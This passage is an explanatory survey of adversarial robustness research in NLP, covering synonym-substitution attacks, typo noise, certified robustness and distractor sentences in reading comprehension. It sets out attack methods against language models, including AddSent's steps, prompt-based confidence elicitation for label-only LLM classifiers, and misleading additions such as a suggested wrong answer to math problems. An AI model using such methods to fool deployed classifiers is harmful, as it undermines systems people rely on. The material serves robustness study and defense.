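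"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" (2020) asked crowd workers to compare original and altered texts side by side and rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The study collected ten ratings for each of 100 successful examples per attack and dataset, and proposed a minimum average of 4 for an acceptable attack. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. A grammar checker found that 50% of TextFooler's altered texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. Workers asked whether single film-review sentences were real or computer-altered were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

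The researchers then set stricter limits to match what people accepted. They asked workers whether swapping one word for another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to set a minimum word similarity of 0.9. Next they generated examples with minimum sentence similarities from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, where workers on average agreed that the meaning had survived. The adjusted attack kept TextFooler's search but used these two limits, a different sentence encoder and the grammar checker.

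| Dataset | Success, original rules | Success, strict rules | Meaning score, original rules | Meaning score, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not tested | not tested |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not tested | not tested |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The word limit caused most of the drop, since without it the attack succeeded on 53% to 87% of texts. A better search would not have recovered much, because the genetic search succeeded on only 12.0% of film-review sentences under the same strict rules. Morris and colleagues concluded that models were fairly robust to existing synonym attacks if those attacks had to preserve meaning and grammar.

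The strict rates could be too low, because a limit based on average ratings also rejects some good synonyms that score below it, or too high, because an average near 4 can still include individual examples that people would reject. Even so, TextFooler's original rates do not measure the share of texts for which BERT misclassifies an equivalent sentence.

### Keeping the label without keeping the meaning

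In a larger survey, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested separately whether altered text keeps its meaning and whether it keeps its correct label. The earlier work had partly conflated the two. The researchers showed 378 people a selection from more than 3,000 short reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks. Participants gave the original reviews the right label 88.8% of the time and the altered ones 71.9%. This table shows four of the attacks. The genetic attack is a later, faster version of the one by Alzantot and colleagues.

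| Attack | People gave the right label | People suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |

People's accuracy in labelling the reviews altered by TextFooler was not significantly different from their accuracy on the originals. This supports Jin and colleagues, whose two judges had mostly agreed about the labels. The low scores for meaning support Morris and colleagues. Both can be right, because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be plainly hostile. A sentiment classifier that labels such a review positive is wrong, however clumsy the sentence. The results for BERT-Attack and CLARE, which both take their replacements from a language model, suggest that there is a real risk of fluent replacements having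 the wrong meaning. People labelled the reviews altered by CLARE with little better than chance accuracy.

Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked reviews, compared with 21.4% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that such attacks pose little threat where people read the text, because a fake news story fails if it looks garbled or no longer makes its false claim. They add that different threats call for different criteria. They sampled only reviews of up to 50 words and balanced light and heavy edits, so their results don't show how often each attack produces bad examples in normal use.

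### What a weak attack can still show

An attack can help developers find defects in a model, even ones that no criminal would bother to exploit. In one attack that followed the strict rules, BERT correctly classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but changing "film" to "films" switched its answer to positive. An altered sentence used to find defects may look odd, as long as its correct label hasn't changed.

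It is hard to tell when a substitution has changed the correct label, because the attack relies on a second model to measure similarity, and that model can also be wrong. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives the example of "Two men are sitting down", which follows from a sentence about two bearded men sitting side by side. Changing it to "Two women are standing down" makes it a contradiction, and the entailment model correctly labeled it as one. But the sentence encoder gave the two versions a similarity score of 0.93, so an attack would record the entailment model's correct answer as an error.

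To find out how common this might be, Morris ran a synonym attack on nine classifiers and a second attack on the similarity models themselves. The second attack replaced at least three words with antonyms while trying to keep the similarity score high. At any given similarity limit, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. This suggests that most recorded failures are real failures of the classifier, but the comparison is between two different searches and doesn't show which of the synonym attack's successes preserved meaning.

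TextFooler has remained a standard test. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) still used it, alongside two other attacks from 2018 and 2019, and explained that TextAttack, the usual software toolkit, offers little support for newer methods. Using the same test makes results easy to compare, but a defense can be good at stopping TextFooler without making a model much more reliable.

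### Training on altered texts and proving robustness

Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's examples to BERT's training data. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on film-review sentences and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. Morris and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with five training runs for each set of data and found no significant change in robustness. They saw results vary a lot between runs and suggested that Jin and colleagues might have trained one model of each kind and seen an improvement by chance. TextFooler's 7,382 examples also slightly lowered accuracy on clean reviews, while the 825 examples that met the strict rules slightly raised it.

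Training on examples can't cover every combination of replacements. If each word in a 200-word review has three possible replacements, the review has 4²⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, versions. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues instead trained models for which they could prove that no combination from a fixed list of replacements would change the label. They used interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values that each number in the network could take.

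Suppose a simple classifier assigns each word a number, adds the numbers and calls the review positive if the total is above 0. In "The plot was dull", "dull" scores −2.0 and its permitted replacements "boring", "tedious" and "flat" score −2.4, −1.8 and −0.9, so the range is −2.4 to −0.9. "Plot" scores 0.1 and its replacements "story" and "tale" score 0.4 and 0.6, for a range of 0.1 to 0.6. The other two words score 0. Two additions, one of the lower ends and one of the upper ends, show that the total must lie between −2.3 and −0.3, so none of the 12 combinations can make the review positive.

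In a deeper network, the ranges become too wide. Suppose the next layer calculates twice the total and then subtracts the total. The result is the total itself, which is never above −0.3. But interval arithmetic treats the two numbers as independent, with one between −4.6 and −0.6 and the other between −2.3 and −0.3, so their difference appears to lie between −4.3 and 1.7. The proof fails even though the classifier is safe. Developers therefore include the worst end of the range in the training loss, which pushes the network toward parameters that keep the ranges narrow.

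A certificate covers only the replacements on the list, so an attacker with a different thesaurus may still succeed. The listed replacements must also preserve meaning. If the list allowed "subtle" to replace "dull", the proof would guarantee that the label stayed the same when it should change. The mathematical guarantee therefore depends on synonym judgments from the same kinds of tools that TextFooler uses.

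Researchers are still working on such bounds. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) tested a method that limits how much a change in the input can affect the output, using convolutional and recurrent networks as well as BERT. *S-GBT* (2026) uses a related bound to pursue certified robustness to word substitution.

### When confidence looks like robustness

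A model can resist TextFooler without being more robust, because the attack relies on small changes in probability. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* by changing only how a classifier reports its confidence. A classifier computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number, called the temperature, never changes which label ranks first, but a low temperature pushes the top probability toward 1 and so hides the small changes the attack needs.

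Suppose the scores for "negative" and "positive" are 2 and 0, and deleting a word lowers the "negative" score to 1.5. The probability of "negative" falls from 0.88 to 0.82, so the attacker learns that the word matters. With T = 0.01, both probabilities are so close to 1 that the attacker sees no difference and has little idea which word to replace first.

On film-review sentences, an ordinary classifier was 17.8% accurate under the TextFooler attack. Making it overconfident raised accuracy under attack to 54.4% without changing its labels on clean text. An attacker can undo this effect by rescaling the classifier's scores to sensible probabilities, searching for adversarial examples on the rescaled version, and then using them on the overconfident one. This brought accuracy back down to 17.8%.

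Developers can produce the same illusion of robustness by accident. One adversarial training method that rescales gradients seemed to raise accuracy under TextFooler to 56.5%, but after calibration the figure was 18.4%. Raina and colleagues recommend rescaling the scores in every test of robustness. They did find a smaller gain that remained after rescaling: training with a very high temperature raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% and lowered accuracy on clean text by about one point.

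### Large language models as classifiers

Developers can now use a general-purpose language model to label text without training it for the task, but commercial services often return only the label, without the probabilities that TextFooler needs. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) describes an attack that estimates these probabilities by prompting the model. The attack first requests several guesses at the label, then a confidence rating for each from "lowest" to "highest", and combines the ratings into an approximate probability. It then replaces up to five words with synonyms, keeping each change that lowers the model's stated confidence in the correct label.

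Against Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, two small open models, the attack succeeded 18% to 46% of the time on film reviews, news topics and yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. Llama's accuracy on film reviews fell from 90.6% to 72.7%. These rates are well below TextFooler's on BERT, but the attacker had less information and could change fewer words. The validity problem also persists with these newer models. In one successful attack, "a refreshingly serious look at young women" became "a blithely serious heed at young women", which is unidiomatic and arguably less complimentary.

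Other attacks use only the model's predicted label. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small group of words that keeps the label stable while the rest of the text changes, then replaces words in that group. In one review the group was "great" and "character". In the paper's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B was highly vulnerable when it labeled texts from instructions alone and more robust after training for the task. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) starts with enough random synonyms to change the label, then searches for a version closer to the original. Guo, Zhong and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, and limited the number of queries because queries cost money and many similar ones could expose the attacker.

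Feedback from the target model seems to matter more to an attack's success than the kind of edit. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B in tasks such as detecting spam and hate speech. An older attack that made typos, swapped synonyms and paraphrased without feedback succeeded at most about 1% of the time. An attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrote each text in response to the target's answers fooled GPT-4o on 47% to 97% of texts, depending on the dataset. Formento and colleagues saw a similar gap on smaller models, where unguided word substitution succeeded less than 4% of the time.

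Meaning is even harder to check when an attack rewrites whole sentences. Sultana and colleagues also used a language model for the check. When they used Llama for every role, a simpler version of their attack appeared to do better than the main one on spam, but many of the simpler version's successes were short fragments of the original message that Llama had rated as highly similar to it.

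## Misspellings and other natural noise

Ordinary typing errors, which researchers call noise, could make the output of 2017 translation models useless. These errors are not adversarial examples, because nobody chose them for their effect on a model. But users make them constantly, so a model that can't handle them fails even without an attacker.

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested three translation models on TED talk transcripts. The model char2char reads and writes single characters, Nematus uses pieces of words, and charCNN builds words from their letters, as HotFlip's news classifier did. Using units smaller than words helps such models translate words they have rarely or never seen.

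Belinkov and Bisk made four kinds of synthetic noise. They swapped two neighboring letters (turning "noise" into "nosie"), scrambled the middle of the word ("nisoe"), scrambled the whole word ("iones"), or replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard ("noide"). Swaps and middle scrambles kept the first and last letters in place, so they applied only to words of at least four letters. For natural noise, Belinkov and Bisk collected real mistakes from Wikipedia's edit histories (French and German) and from language learners' writing (German and Czech). They then replaced every word for which they had a recorded mistake, which changed 40% of the German words in the test set.

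They measured quality with BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100:

BLEU = 100 · BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of words in the model's translation that also appear in the human translation, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. BP lowers the score of translations that are too short. If the human translation is "the plot was very dull" and the model produces "the plot was very boring", the four shares are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, and the score is 67. BLEU gives no credit for the synonym. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set. This table shows the results for German to English.

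| Model | Clean | Swaps | Full scramble | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 0.28 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 10.68 |

Natural errors look less damaging than swaps, but they also changed fewer words. Both tests were much harsher than normal typing. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) later tested a Transformer on lower rates of natural errors. Its German score fell from 34.20 to 32.73 when 2.4% of the words contained an error, to 27.93 at 9.7%, and to 12.49 at 39.4%. An occasional typo therefore did little harm, but the translation of a badly typed message could become unreadable.

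People cope much better with scrambled words than translation models do. Belinkov and Bisk gave a native German speaker a scrambled version of a popular text, which claims that the order of the letters in a word hardly matters as long as the first and last are right. The speaker, who had never seen the text, translated it without trouble. The char2char model produced a sentence that repeatedly called Cambridge University one of the most important features of Cambridge University.

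### Correcting the spelling first

Belinkov and Bisk tested whether spelling correction would help by running misspelled text through Google's spell checker before Google Translate, accepting the first suggestion for each mistake. On French, natural errors lowered the BLEU score from 43.3 to 16.7, and correction raised it only to 21.4. The German score fell from 38.7 to 18.6 and recovered to 25.0. The Czech score fell from 26.5 to 12.3 with the errors, and correction lowered it further, to 11.2. Czech words have many endings, so the checker often offered a long list of candidates, and choosing the right one requires knowledge of grammar. A corrector that used more context might have done better.

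### Ignoring letter order and training on noise

A model's design can also make it immune to some noise. Belinkov and Bisk built one that represents each word as the average of its letters' embeddings. Scrambling a word's letters then has no effect, so "nosie" and "noise" look identical, but so do real words with the same letters, such as "form" and "from". On French, this model scored 34.26 on both clean and scrambled text, about 8 points below charCNN's score on clean text. It scored 12.58 with natural errors and only 4.27 with keyboard typos, which change the average by introducing a new letter.

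The other remedy was to add noise to the training text while keeping the correct translations. This table shows how charCNN performed on German after this training.

| Noise in training | Clean | Swaps | Full scramble | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Swaps | 32.66 | 34.76 | 2.19 | 4.78 | 13.37 |
| Full scramble | 33.65 | 33.44 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
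| Keyboard typos | 32.87 | 10.13 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Natural errors | 25.79 | 8.20 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| Full scramble, keyboard typos and natural errors | 31.29 | 30.93 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

Training on one kind of noise protected a model very well against that kind and hardly at all against others, except that a model trained on full scrambles could also handle swaps. Only training on a mixture of noise protected against every kind, but it lowered the score on clean text by 3.5 points.

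The researchers looked for an explanation in charCNN's filters, each of which applies a set of weights to six neighboring characters. Training on full scrambles made the weights in each filter nearly equal, so the model had in effect learned to average the letters, which doesn't help when a typo replaces one of them. The weights varied much more after training on keyboard typos or natural errors, and training on the mixture produced an intermediate amount of variation.

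Natural errors also differ from all four kinds of synthetic error. In a sample of about 40 German mistakes, 34% came from spelling a word as it sounds, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and 32% from leaving out letters. Training on natural errors worked, but the training and test errors came from the same lists, so some of the test misspellings were already in the training data.

Karpukhin and colleagues showed that training on synthetic noise could help with natural errors if it included the right kinds of noise. They left 60% of training words clean and altered the rest, in equal shares, by deleting a letter, inserting one, replacing one at random or swapping two. When the test text contained as many natural errors as possible, this training raised the German score from 12.49 to 23.34, recovering half of the loss caused by the errors. It recovered 28% of the loss on French and about 20% on Czech,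 and scores on clean text changed by less than a point. Deletions mattered most, which fits the many missing letters in the German sample. Without them the German score was only 14.96, whereas leaving out swaps made almost no difference. Belinkov and Bisk had not trained on deletions or insertions.

The same training gave no clear gain on Reddit posts. BLEU fell from 21.1 to 20.6 from English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 from French to English. Karpukhin and colleagues pointed out that the posts contain relatively few spelling mistakes. The posts are hard to translate because of slang, new names, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique", none of which resemble random typos.

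### A word recognizer in front of the classifier

Errors chosen to cause the most mistakes are a harder test for a model than random ones. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) tried every one-character edit inside a film review's words of at least four letters until one changed a classifier's label. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8%. Of 50 edited reviews that had fooled a classifier and were then checked, 48 still expressed the original sentiment.

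Pruthi and colleagues defended the classifier with a separate recurrent network that predicts the intended words and passes them on to it. The network represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between, and uses the rest of the sentence as context. They trained it on reviews with artificial typos. Because this recognizer had a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, they compared three ways to handle a word it couldn't identify: leave it unchanged, pass it to a second recognizer with a larger vocabulary, or replace it with the neutral word "a".

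| Defense for BERT | Words misread | Accuracy, no attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | n/a | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Existing spell checker | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recognizer, unknown words unchanged | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recognizer with second recognizer | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recognizer, unknown words become "a" | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

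The recognizer that made the fewest errors on words did not give the best protection. Pruthi and colleagues explained this with a measure called sensitivity, the number of different inputs that reach the classifier divided by the number of misspellings tried, averaged over sentences. For example, an attacker might try 40 misspellings of "beautiful", and the recognizer might restore 36 of them. If it leaves the other four unchanged, the classifier receives five different inputs, and the sensitivity is 5/40, or 12.5%. If it turns all four into "a", the classifier receives only two, so the sensitivity falls to 5% and the attacker has fewer chances to find an input that fools the classifier.

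When there was no attack, replacing unrecognized words with "a" lowered BERT's accuracy from 89% to 84% on judging whether two sentences were paraphrases, because the method also replaced correctly spelled names.

### What changed with larger models

Larger models became much more robust to typos, mostly without any of these defenses. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) compared small models trained for one pair of languages with two large open models and GPT-3.5. It scored translations with COMET, a trained model that depends less than BLEU on exact wording. From German to English, all four systems scored between 88 and 90 on clean text. With a letter swap in every word, the estimated loss was 66 points for the small model, 18 and 29 for the large open models, and only 4 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was less robust on Korean, where it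 lost 21 points with swaps.

Size alone doesn't explain the improvement. Swaps affected two multilingual models of similar size (1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters) very differently, and the smaller did almost as badly as the single-pair model. None of the open models used techniques designed for robustness.

Spelling correction became less useful as the models improved. A neural corrector raised the small English-to-French model's score by more than 40 points when at least half the words contained errors, but slightly lowered GPT-3.5's. On Reddit posts, correction lowered every model's score by at least a point.

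GPT-4 did better still, restoring scrambled text almost perfectly in a 2023 study by Cao and colleagues that Peters and Martins cite. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) describes it as almost as resilient to misspellings as people are. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a system that uses a language model to score students' answers and found that spelling errors had almost no effect until they reached about 30% of characters.

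### Where current models still lose accuracy

Typos still reduce accuracy on tasks that depend on exact details. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models of up to 13 billion parameters in 12 languages. They based the typos on each language's keyboard layout to imitate real typing, and left all numbers intact. At a typo rate of 10%, the average scores of the versions trained to follow instructions were 3.7% to 9.9% lower than on clean text, in relative terms. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another remained relatively easy with typos, but math scores fell sharply. At a typo rate of 40%, the average math score of Google's Gemma models fell from about 48 to 33.

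Realistic typos did less damage than random ones, which were generated without considering the keyboard layout. At the 40% rate, one Gemma model scored 42.7 on math problems with realistic typos and 26.0 with random ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models have already seen common human typos in their training data. Tests that use random edits can therefore exaggerate the effect of real typos.

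In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Keyboard typos in 10% of words lowered its average accuracy on four tasks from 90.8% to 81.5% with extended reasoning off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it on. The larger drop with reasoning is surprising, but the test used only 100 questions per task and needs to be repeated on a larger sample.

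Some of these losses occurred because the edit changed the right answer, as with synonyms. Zhu and colleagues also altered numerals, and if a swap turns 15 into 51, nobody can recover the original number. On math problems that four smaller models had solved, swaps that hit a numeral made the answer wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% for other swaps. The 33% figure is better evidence of a real weakness because those swaps left the numerals intact.

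Zhu and colleagues attribute that weakness to the way a typo can split a familiar word into unusual tokens, which draw much of the model's attention. When they restored the original tokens, accuracy recovered fully. But splitting alone isn't enough to cause failure. Errors that imitated faulty text scanning split words even more than swaps did, yet barely lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy, apparently because the model was used to the resulting tokens.

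Correcting typos before a model answers can do more harm than the typos themselves. When Zhu and colleagues had a small Llama model correct each prompt before answering it, the model's accuracy on questions about a passage fell from 73% to 13% because it rewrote facts that the questions depended on. An ordinary spell checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to keyboard typos on that task, but slightly worsened the results for swaps.

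The remaining losses affect some users more than others. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, a 10% typo rate lowered the average score of Alibaba's Qwen models by 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) notes that most typo research has focused on English, although Japanese and Chinese users make different mistakes because they type through software that converts their keystrokes into characters. People writing in a second language often combine typos with grammatical errors, and *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) says the combined effect has been little studied. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) raise a similar concern about people who go to court without a lawyer, since legal benchmarks use questions that experts have tidied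 up. When they added typos to 100 law exam questions, the accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell, though one model began several answers by noting that the question probably contained a typo.

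## Distractor sentences in reading comprehension

The distractor sentences that Jia and Liang added to paragraphs resemble the question but don't answer it. They exploit a model's overstability, whereas typos and synonyms exploit its oversensitivity. One paragraph says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. A model called BiDAF Ensemble answered correctly at first, but it answered "Jeff Dean" after they added a sentence about a quarterback of that name who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

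The questions came from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Every answer is a run of words in the paragraph. Researchers usually score answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of words in the model's answer that are also in the correct answer, and R is the share of words in the correct answer that are also in the model's answer. If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the model gives "quarterback John Elway", P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.8, or 80 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. In 2017 the best system scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2.

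### How AddSent builds a distractor

Jia and Liang called their main attack AddSent. They illustrated its four steps with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. The attack changes the question's meaning. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with words that have similar embeddings. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
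2. It invents an answer of the same type as the real one, using a list of 26 types with one fake answer each. In this case the list supplies "Central Park".
3. About 50 grammatical rules turn the new question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers each correct the sentence, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

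The attacker adds each surviving version to the end of the paragraph, queries the model, and keeps the version that produces the worst answer. This requires only a few queries and no access to the model's gradients or probabilities. A variant, AddOneSent, adds a randomly chosen surviving version and requires no access to the model.

A third attack, AddAny, adds ten words that need not form a sentence. It starts with random common words, then tries replacing each in turn with 20 other common words and every word from the question. It keeps whichever word most lowers the model's expected F1, the average score of all possible answers weighted by the probability the model gives them. The attacker has to run a new search for each question, which can take thousands of queries, whereas a single later universal trigger could force a chosen answer on many SQuAD questions.

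### Models and people

Jia and Liang used 1,000 SQuAD questions. They developed the attacks on four models and then tried AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve more. This table shows average F1 scores.

| | No attack | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddAny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Four original models | 75.7 | 43.4 | 31.3 | 6.7 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 | not tested |

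The measured human score drops 13.1 points under AddSent, mostly because the attack keeps the worst of up to five results. A model normally gives the same answer to the same text, so its worst result shows what an attacker could achieve, but people make occasional slips whatever the paragraph says. If readers slip on 5% of questions, the chance that at least one of five separate groups slips on a given question is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

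AddOneSent is the fairer comparison because people and models each get one attempt with one added sentence. People lost 3.4 points and the sixteen models lost an average of 28.8. Under AddSent, 96.6% of the four original models' wrong answers came from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% of people's.

The added sentences also left the correct answer unchanged much more reliably than most automatic synonym substitutions did. Jia and Liang checked 100 that had fooled BiDAF Ensemble and found only one that could pass as an answer to the question. This reliability depended on crowd workers, who had edited and filtered every sentence.

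### How much was word matching?

The errors suggest that the models relied heavily on finding text that looked like the question. BiDAF Ensemble still answered correctly under AddSent more often when the original paragraph repeated part of the question word for word. Four consecutive words from the question appeared in the paragraph in 41.5% of its successes and 21.0% of its failures. It also did better on short questions, where changing one word leaves little overlap between the question and the distractor. In one failure, the question asked how Kenya curbs corruption, the added sentence said that Tanzania was curbing corruption, and the model answered "corruption".

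Word matching doesn't explain the whole effect, because a variant that searched only common words, without drawing on the question, still lowered the four models' average score to 46.1. AddAny's gibberish transferred poorly between models. Word sequences that cut one model's score to 7.6 left the other three between 54 and 61. AddSent's sentences transferred much better. Those chosen against BiDAF Ensemble cut its score to 34.2 and the other three models' scores to between 32.7 and 38.3. This suggests that AddSent exploited a weakness the models shared, while AddAny mostly found quirks of individual models.

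The shared weakness may come from the data. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, point out that most SQuAD answers are in sentences worded much like the question. A model can therefore usually find the answer by picking the sentence closest to the question, and training does little to teach it anything else. On this view, AddSent shows what models had learned from SQuAD, not the limit of what they could learn.

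BERT did better, but distractor sentences still lowered its scores. In *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019), Yang, Cui and colleagues measured its F1 at 91.4 on ordinary SQuAD questions, about human level, but 71.1 on AddOneSent and 61.0 on AddSent. Adding noise to the embeddings during training raised the last two scores by only 1.4 and 2.5 points, and Yang and colleagues attributed most of the gain to better reading comprehension in general. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reported a larger improvement, about 5% in F1, for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

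### Learning to ignore the last sentence

Training BiDAF on distractors protected it against AddSent, but helped little against a modified version of the attack. Jia and Liang ran the first three steps of AddSent on SQuAD's training questions and retrained BiDAF on the original and altered paragraphs together. Its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the list of fake answers, so that a fake person was "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". Against this version, the retrained model scored 39.2, only slightly above the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

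Wang and Bansal tested this explanation on a stronger model. They compared training on AddSent examples with training on more varied distractors, which they inserted at random positions with fake answers drawn from all of SQuAD. In both cases, altered paragraphs made up 20% of the training data. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Training | No distractor | At the end | At the start | Random position | At the start, new fake answers |
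|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With varied distractors | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The distractor's position affected scores more than the choice of fake answers did. A model trained with distractors only at the start had the reverse problem, scoring 79.81 when the test distractor was at the start and 60.22 when it was at the end. When training used random positions but kept the old list of fake answers, the score on new fake answers fell by only about 3 points. Varying both positions and fake answers in training removed both shortcuts, but the model may still have learned to recognize sentences made by AddSent's rules, since all the tests used those rules.

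Training on distractors can also make a model too sensitive to harmless changes. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, trained BERT on AddSent examples and questions with no answer in the paragraph. On questions or passages reworded with synonyms, its F1 was 26.4, compared with 73.1 after ordinary training. Many of the models had learned to declare questions unanswerable, which may explain the drop. When the training data also included ordinary and reworded examples, BERT scored 76.5 on the reworded test and 84.1 on the test where the meaning had changed.

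### Cats and reasoning models

Language models now often read search results, files and long conversations before they answer, so irrelevant text is part of normal use. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would mislead reasoning models when added to any math problem. These models write out intermediate steps before answering and are slow and expensive to attack directly, so the researchers first attacked a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3. For up to 20 rounds, GPT-4o proposed additions to a problem, DeepSeek V3 tried to solve it, and a third model checked the answer.

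The attack succeeded on 574 of 1,618 problems, and 114 of those attacks also worked on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The researchers checked the successful prompts by hand and found that only 60% kept the original problem's meaning. They then selected three additions that didn't depend on the problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They tested these on 225 other problems, using R1 and a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's output.

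| Addition | R1's error rate, relative to normal | Smaller model's error rate, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Saving advice | 1.7 times | 1.94 times |
| Cats | 1.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Suggested answer | 2.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Any of the three | 3.0 times | 2.83 times |

According to the paper's abstract, the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but these results show no effect on R1 and a modest effect on the smaller model. The most effective addition for R1 suggested an answer, so it wasn't irrelevant to the problem. On a geometry problem whose answer is 61, R1 ran into contradictions, noted that the problem suggested a number around 175, and answered 175.

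The tripling of R1's error rate, from 1.5% to 4.5%, has the same flaw as the worst-of-five scores for people. A problem counts as a failure if any of the three additions leads to an error, so R1 has three chances to make a random error on each problem. If three harmless sentences each had an independent 1.5% error rate, the combined rate would be about 4.4%. The real chance rate is probably lower, because errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, but the 4.5% figure is weak evidence of an attack. The additions may have had a clearer effect on the cost of running R1, because 16.2% of its responses grew to more than twice their original length.

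### Similar text and meaningless text

Distractors that resemble the question still lower scores the most. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on 11 datasets with random documents, unrelated chat histories, or distractors that a language model had written for each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents and to 48.0 with the tailored distractors. These are harmonic means, which give extra weight to low scores; the ordinary average fell from 80.2 to 57.0 with tailored distractors. Scores fell from 87.3 to 37.4 on questions that require combining facts from several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition math.

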